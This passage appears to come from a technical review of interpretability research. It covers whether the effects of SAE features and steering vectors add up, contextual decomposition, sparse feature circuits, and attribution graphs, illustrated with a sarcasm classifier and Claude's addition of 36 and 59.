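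*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) fits each conceptor to examples from both ends of a scale, such as positive and negative sentiment. Conceptors steered sentiment, political leaning and depression at least as well as adding steering vectors did, and the text was more fluent. The paper attributes this to conceptors shrinking activations instead of shifting them. Users can combine conceptors without retraining, but they still have to measure what the combination does to the output.

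### Do the effects of SAE features add up?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the separate effects of SAE features predict their joint effect. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token. They removed some of these features from the activations, left everything else unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. They usually measured the output as the difference between two logits, such as those of the correct and incorrect verb forms.

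Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets, so they sampled 384. They used 256 of these to fit an additive model with a constant and one number per feature, and the other 128 to test its predictions. The share of the variation that the best additive model leaves unexplained is the SAE Additivity Residual:

SAR₁ = E[(g(S) − a(S))²] / Var[g(S)]

Here g(S) is the output when the model keeps only those of the 16 features that are in S, a(S) is the additive prediction, and E and Var are the average and variance over subsets. A SAR₁ of 0.05 means the additive prediction explains 95% of the variance.

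We can calculate SAR₁ for the conjunctive classifier by treating its two concepts as features:

| Features kept | Logit | Best additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| positive wording | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| bad situation | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| both | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The average squared error is 1 and the variance of the logits is 4.125, so SAR₁ is 0.24. SAR₁ is 0 for the additive classifier.

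Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours: copying a name, matching a verb to its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying the indirect object of a sentence and comparing numbers. Across the 18 pairs of model and behaviour, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so an additive model explained roughly 92 to 98% of the variance for a typical prompt.

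To test whether this was a property of the SAE features or just of the layer, they randomly rotated the 16 directions within the space they span, keeping their total the same. The SAE features had a lower median SAR₁ than the rotated directions in all 18 settings. The advantage was large for verb agreement in Mistral (0.0218 versus 0.1196) but sometimes tiny, as in Mistral's number comparisons (0.0646 versus 0.0656).

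The choice of layer also mattered. The main results come from fairly late layers, where less computation remains for features to interact. For fact recall in Mistral, the median was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.06 at layer 24. The rotated directions usually showed the same drop, so part of it is not due to the SAE.

### What pairs add

Ma and colleagues then added a term for each of the 120 pairs of features. They compared the predicted and measured orders of the test subsets' outputs, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the two orders are identical. The average correlation rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959, and it improved in every setting. Replacing the pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples gave worse predictions, so the gain didn't come just from having more terms.

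Rank correlation can be high even when interactions are strong. In the table for the conjunctive classifier, the additive predictions rank the four cases correctly, but their errors are large.

A model with a low SAR₁ can also have one strong interaction among many additive effects. Suppose a model has the two features of the conjunctive classifier and 14 others that each add 2.5 to the logit. The variance rises to 26 and SAR₁ falls to 0.04, in the middle of the range that Ma and colleagues found, but the interaction contrast for the pair is still 4. For a particular pair, its own term is therefore a better guide than SAR₁.

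They also tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering vectors, added at different layers of Llama-3.1 8B, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of 14 subject areas. The additive model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Adding terms for pairs of vectors reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.5874 to 0.7790. But these terms lowered the correlation in four subjects, most of all in law, where it fell from 0.51 to 0.42. With only 100 questions per subject, the extra terms may have fitted noise.

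Part of the difference between this test and the earlier ones may come from the measure. Accuracy changes only when a different option gets the highest logit. If the right option's logit is 3 below the highest and each of two vectors raises it by 2, neither vector alone changes the answer but both together do, even though their effects on the logit add up exactly.

The study supports using separate scores for many simple behaviours, at least in late layers and with SAE features, but it also shows that these scores can predict combinations poorly in a harder task. Sarcasm was not among the six main behaviours. Even a low SAR₁ for sarcasm in a late layer might only mean that an earlier layer had already combined wording and situation into a single feature.

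### Adding steering vectors

People who steer language models often want several properties at once, such as a short answer in German. The simplest method is to add a vector for each property, but the vectors may point in partly similar or partly opposite directions. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone at one layer, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone.

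If all the vectors have length 1, adding the expert vector cuts the push towards conciseness from 1 to 0.55, while adding the empathetic vector raises the push towards a casual tone to 1.46. *ORBIT* therefore rotates activations towards all the desired properties together. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) keeps addition, but first transforms the activation space so that the vectors are at right angles to each other.

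Adding the vectors at different layers can also help. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, found that language vectors worked best in earlier layers and conciseness vectors in middle ones. Adding each at its best layer changed both properties in the same answer, but the combination became less reliable as the vectors grew more similar in later layers. Their example of a short German answer contains several grammatical mistakes, so it helps to read some of the outputs as well as check the scores.

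Two concept vectors can be at right angles and still have effects that don't add up, as with the vectors for positive wording and a bad situation in the conjunctive classifier. The right angle only prevents one vector from directly strengthening or weakening the other, and later layers can still make their effects interact.

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, let the strength of each vector depend on the current activations. A small trained function, called a gate, sets the strength at every layer. They combined nine languages with behaviours such as formality and humour in nine models, and scored the answers from 0 to 100:

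| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

The averages include behaviours other than style, so the scores for style alone may differ. All three steering methods used the same kind of fixed directions, which suggests that strengths chosen for one property often don't suit a combination. But the gates trained together also learned from examples with both properties, which may explain part of their lead. Their success isn't evidence that effects add up, because each gate can respond to changes the other vectors make.

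Steering can also have side effects. On general knowledge tests with two Llama models, accuracy fell from 70.7% without steering to 63.9% with jointly trained gates and to 41.6% with constant strengths.

### Overlap between extracted features

Two overlapping vectors matter little to each other if they are never active for the same input. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore measure the interference between two SAE features as a product of three numbers:

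interference = overlap × share of inputs with both active × average product of their activations on those inputs

For directions of length 1, the overlap is their cosine similarity. If two such features have an overlap of 0.5 and both have an activation of 1, the squared length of their sum is 3, compared with 2 if they were at right angles. Costa and Tolooshams call this lengthening constructive interference. A negative overlap makes the sum shorter, which they call destructive interference. Neither term means that the effect is good or bad for the model.

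Among several kinds of SAE trained on the activations of a small language model, those with the tightest restrictions on their weights reduced the overlap mainly between features that were often active together, and left other overlaps alone. A list of cosine similarities can therefore exaggerate how much an SAE's features interfere in practice.

The average can also understate a problem with a rare combination. Suppose features for positive wording and a bad situation have an overlap of 0.5 and are active together in only 0.25% of sentences, each with an activation of 1. Their average interference is only 0.00125, but the overlap has its full effect in those sentences, which are the ones that matter for sarcasm. It is therefore better to calculate the interference for them separately.

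This measure describes how an SAE rebuilds activations. It doesn't show whether the effects of the features on the model's answer add up.

### Testing a combination before relying on it

A user who wants to add two concept vectors, or to predict their joint effect from separate scores, can test the combination as follows:

1. Compare the vectors at the layer where they will be added. A cosine similarity far from 0 means that each vector also pushes towards or away from the other concept.
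2. Average the activations of inputs with both concepts, with only one and with neither. Subtract the "neither" average from the other three, and check whether the result for both concepts is close to the sum of the results for each. This answers the first question, about representation.
3. Choose a strength that keeps the activations within the range of real inputs. Ma and colleagues found that halving the changes made the effects more nearly additive in eight of nine settings, so a test with weak vectors may not hold for strong ones.
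4. Compute the interaction contrast for the two vectors at that strength. Gradient scores can't replace this step, because they always add up.
5. Repeat the measurement on many new inputs and at more than one layer, with random vectors of the same length as a control.
6. With more than two vectors, measure a random sample of the combinations and fit an additive model to part of it. Then add the pairs and check on the rest whether the predictions improve. Look at the terms for the pairs that matter, as well as the overall error.
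7. Read some of the outputs and run an unrelated test, since a combination can produce the intended properties and still damage the rest of the answer.

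## Tracing the operations that combine features inside a network

An interaction contrast can show that a sarcasm detector treats positive wording and bad situations as a combination, but not where or how the network combines them. To find out, a user has to trace the calculation layer by layer. The first attempts used small networks and single phrases. Newer methods break a network's activations into many sparse features, sometimes millions, and map how these affect one another.

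### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, studied LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers, the state, after each word. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits the state into two parts:

state = β + γ

Here β is what a chosen phrase contributes by itself, and γ is everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words.

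When an LSTM multiplies a₁ + a₂ by b₁ + b₂, where 1 marks the phrase and 2 marks the other words, the product has four terms. The method puts a₁b₁ into β and the other three into γ. An LSTM also passes sums through nonlinear functions such as tanh, and the method divides each result between the parts using their Shapley values. For example, if the phrase and the other words each contribute 1 to the sum, the result is tanh(2) = 0.96, and each part gets 0.48.

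After the last word, a weighted sum of β gives the phrase's score. The effect of negation is then

interaction = score("not good") − score("not") − score("good")

In an invented example, a model outputs −1.5 for two words together, −0.5 and 2 for the words separately, and 0 for neither word. The interaction contrast is −1.5 − (−0.5) − 2 + 0 = −3.

Murdoch and colleagues tested an LSTM that classified 87.2% of film reviews correctly. The interaction scores clearly separated phrases such as "isn't a bad film" from phrases such as "isn't very interesting", and both kinds scored near the extremes of all the interactions measured. When they blanked out words and recorded the change in the output, the scores for the two kinds overlapped. The clear separation in the interaction scores is good evidence that the LSTM had learned to let "not" change the effect of other words, instead of just counting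 it as a negative word.

The exact scores are less reliable. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the method is an approximation and can misallocate credit between a phrase and its interactions. In the tanh example, each part alone would give 0.76, so their interaction is −0.56, and the method misallocates half of it to β. The method also depends on the structure of LSTMs, so it doesn't carry over directly to today's language models.

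### Matrices that act like NOT, AND and OR

Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, looked for the operations themselves. They trained two networks to play a game in which a speaker receives up to 20 objects, some marked, and produces a message of 64 numbers. The listener receives the objects and the message and has to pick the marked ones. The networks' training included no human language, but people had played the same game, so Andreas and Klein had thousands of human descriptions with matching logical formulas.

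To find out what a message meant, they gave it to the listener along with other scenes. They treated the message and a formula as equivalent if the listener always picked the objects that the formula described. They then collected pairs of messages with opposite meanings and fitted a matrix that turned one into the other. For AND and OR, they fitted matrices that turned the sum of two messages into the message for their combination.

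The table shows how often the listener's choices matched the logical formula when they applied these matrices to new messages.

| Operation | Single objects | Whole scenes | All scenes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | 97% | 81% | 45% |
| AND | 90% | 56% | 37% |
| OR | 92% | 54% | 19% |

Random choices would match for 50% of objects. A rule that picks only exact copies of the originally marked objects matched 81% for AND, which makes the AND result less impressive.

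The result for NOT is strong, and it shows that messages with opposite meanings have a regular arrangement. But the researchers applied the matrix themselves, so the speaker may still produce "not green" without starting from "green".

### Feature circuits

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word's activations separately. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trace behaviour through these parts as follows:

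1. Train SAEs on the activations at every layer. Write the activations as a sum of SAE features plus an error term, which is whatever the SAE fails to rebuild.
2. Choose pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and an output to explain, such as log P("are") − log P("is").
3. Estimate each feature's indirect effect, which is the change in the output when that feature takes its value from the other input.
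4. Keep the features and error terms with large effects, and do the same for the connections between them.
5. Label the features by looking at what activates them or what they cause.
6. Set everything outside this circuit to its average value and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

Measuring every effect in step 3 directly would take too many runs. The simplest approximation multiplies the gradient by the change in the feature's activation. This underestimates effects in early layers, so Marks and colleagues use gradients from ten points between the feature's two activation values.

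They tested the method on Pythia-70M, a small language model, which had to match verbs to their subjects. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of its performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They caution that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because a single error term can contain a lot of information.

In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". To get a circuit small enough to label, the researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. Others detect the start of the clause about the managers and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. This small circuit preserved only 21% of the performance, so it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

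The labels were still useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read the features in its circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and from 24.4% to 76.0% for the group with the worst results.

A circuit found by intervening on a network can omit some of the features the network combines, depending on the direction of the intervention. Noising starts with both features present and removes one. If either feature is enough to produce the output (an OR), removing one changes nothing. Denoising starts with neither feature and restores one, which has no effect when both are necessary (an AND). *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising can't recover every input to an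 OR and denoising can't recover every input to an AND.

The interaction contrast is a concept's effect under noising minus its effect under denoising.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE rebuilds activations, whereas a transcoder imitates a calculation: it takes an MLP's input and predicts its output by way of sparse features. In their cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs, which makes the chains of features shorter. The result is an attribution graph, a map of how features affect one another for a single prompt:

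1. Train the transcoder. The largest one for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Add error terms to correct its mistakes, and fix the attention patterns, which determine where each head takes its information from. The output for this prompt then matches the original model's exactly.
3. For each pair of connected features, multiply the earlier feature's activation by the weight that connects it to the later one. This product is the edge between them. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature is active if this input exceeds a threshold.
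4. Prune the graph. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. Group features with similar roles and name the groups.
6. Change the activations of a group in the original model, and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### How a graph can hide an AND

Suppose a sarcasm detector's attribution graph for "Lovely, the train is late again" includes features for positive wording and a bad situation, each with an activation of 1.

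| From | To | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| positive wording | sarcasm feature | 0.5 |
| bad situation | sarcasm feature | 0.5 |
| sarcasm feature | logit | 4 |
| positive wording | logit | 0.5 |
| bad situation | logit | 0.5 |

The sarcasm feature's input is 1. The feature outputs this number if it is active and 0 otherwise. With a constant of −2, the logit is 3.

The graph looks like a description of two concepts combining into sarcasm. But whether they really interact depends on the sarcasm feature's threshold, which the edges don't show:

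| Concepts present | Input to sarcasm feature | Logit with threshold 0.75 | Logit with threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| one | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A threshold of 0.75 gives the conjunctive classifier and 0.25 gives the additive one, but the two classifiers have identical graphs for the sarcastic sentence.

An intervention that removes positive wording can distinguish the additive classifier from the conjunctive one. According to the edges, positive wording contributes 0.5 directly and 0.5 × 4 = 2 through the sarcasm feature, so removing it should lower the logit by 2.5. The additive classifier's logit does fall by 2.5, but the conjunctive classifier's falls by 4.5 because the sarcasm feature switches off.

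The size of the change also matters. Ameisen and colleagues often set features to the opposite of their original value. Setting positive wording to −1 would reduce the sarcasm feature's input to 0 and switch it off in both classifiers. A better way to find an AND is to set each concept to 0 and record all four outputs, or to draw a graph for each of the four kinds of sentence.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

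Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines features to complete the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The model computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates features for sums that end in 5. Features for the approximate size of the two numbers activate a feature for sums near 92. Together, the two paths lead to the answer, 95.

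The "_6 + _9" feature is necessary because a feature's input is a sum. Suppose a single feature had to detect sums of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So if it is active for the first two, it must also be active, incorrectly, for at least one of the others. For the same reason, one feature can compute AND or OR from two concepts but not XOR.

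They tested the graph by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time:

| Group reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| "ends in 6" | weakens the last-digit path and leaves the size path mostly intact; the answer becomes 98 |
| "ends in 9" | the same, but the answer becomes 91 |
| approximate size of either number | weakens the size path and leaves the last-digit path alone |
| "_6 + _9" | spreads the answers over a range of about 5 |
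| "sum ends in 95" | spreads the answers over a wider range |

The model would answer 98 if it added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By that logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it didn't. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

These results are good evidence for two separate paths. They don't by themselves show that "_6 + _9" is an AND, because reversing one input could also switch off an additive feature. Running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 gives better evidence, because it shows exactly when each feature is active. Few other tasks allow such a complete test. Even for addition, the researchers had first mislabelled a "_6 + _9" feature as "sum ends in 5" after reading examples of ordinary text that activated it.

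### Sarcasm and negation

No circuit study of sarcasm or irony appears to have been published as of October 2026. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) notes that it is still unclear what information a model uses to identify sarcasm. The graph above therefore only illustrates what such a circuit might look like.

Of the cases researchers have traced, negation is the closest to an operation that combines features. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that models build a representation of the negated concept and also suppress the original one. Shortcuts in some attention heads work against this, which helps explain why models sometimes seem to ignore a "not".

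*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies attention heads and neurons with three effects: suppressing the original answer, promoting its category and favouring particular alternatives. After "The capital of France is not", for example, these effects might lower the score of "Paris", raise the scores of cities in general and favour "Lyon". Two directions can be geometrically separate without having different causal roles, so the paper tests the roles by intervening on held-out predictions.

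*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) also finds that some attention heads in the middle to late layers of two language models help with negation tasks. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) finds that switching off a few heads makes GPT-2 less sensitive to negation on the dataset used to find them, but more sensitive on a second dataset. Researchers should therefore test a circuit on sentences from another source before treating it as the model's general way of handling negation.

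Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can miss the role of attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. The graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Sarcasm could cause the same problem. If an attention head carried information about "lovely" to the end of the sentence only when the situation was bad, the graph would show a simple edge from "lovely" without the condition.

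### Do the features belong to the model?

All of this assumes that the sparse features are the ones the model uses. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* questions this assumption by distinguishing features of the activations, which describe patterns in a layer's numbers, from features of the model, which the model uses in later calculations. A method that studies each layer's activations in isolation may find features of the activations but miss features of the model.

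Activations can preserve patterns in the data that the model never uses. An SAE can also learn a feature for a combination that the model never treats as one. Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE is trained to keep as few features active as possible. It can represent a red square with a single "red square" feature instead of separate "red" and "square" features, so it will tend to learn the four combinations. Similarly, an SAE could find a "positive wording about a bad situation" feature in the additive sarcasm detector, even though the detector never treats the two as a combination.

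SAEs don't always learn combinations. If an input has three active features of each of two kinds, representing every pair takes nine active features, but representing them separately takes only six. Either way, the choice depends on which description uses fewer active features, not on what the model does next.

Critics reply that the combined features are still informative, because someone who knows how the model responds to red squares and red circles can work out how it responds to red. They add that researchers can usefully study a model at more than one level of detail. Apollo Research answers that the same defence would apply to raw neurons, which also contain all the information, and that researchers look for features to make the model's calculation easier to understand.

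Interventions can help show whether a model uses a feature, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing a direction can have the expected effect on the output and still give a misleading picture of how the model normally produces it. A description that fits a feature well doesn't prove the model uses it either, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that common scores for such descriptions fail to separate trained networks from random ones.

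Apollo Research considers transcoders a step in the right direction because they use information about the calculation, but expects the basic versions to have similar problems. It also acknowledges that its argument doesn't prove the approach will fail, but the argument is still a good reason not to treat an SAE feature for a combination as proof of an interaction. The additivity tests in the previous section have the advantage of measuring the model's output directly.

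### What tracing asks of the user

Tracing requires access to a model's weights and activations, so an outsider can't trace a detector that only returns answers. For models with public weights, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library and a website for exploring the graphs. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes and displays graphs and lets users change features, but it works only on models that already have trained transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work.

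Training new transcoders takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

The user also has to choose the prompts. A graph explains one answer to one prompt and normally includes only active features, so it can't show that a feature is missing because something suppressed it. Comparing prompts that differ in one concept helps with this. For sarcasm, the sets of four sentences from the interaction test would be a good choice.

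Labelling takes a lot of work because even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes. Features can also be narrower than the concept the user has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. A user looking for one "sarcasm" feature might find dozens, each for a different kind of sarcasm, and have to group them by hand.

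A language model can suggest labels, but they need checking. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) discuss an early study in which GPT-4 described 307,200 neurons. Another model then predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Feldhus and Kopf consider the automatic description of whole circuits an unsolved problem.

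Finally, part of the calculation will remain unexplained. Without error terms, the largest transcoder for Ameisen and colleagues' smaller test model gave the same next word as the original model for only half of the test prompts. For one disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph didn't show why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Graphs predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. It is therefore safest to rely on short stretches of a graph, such as the step from two concepts to the feature that joins them, and to test each one in the original model.
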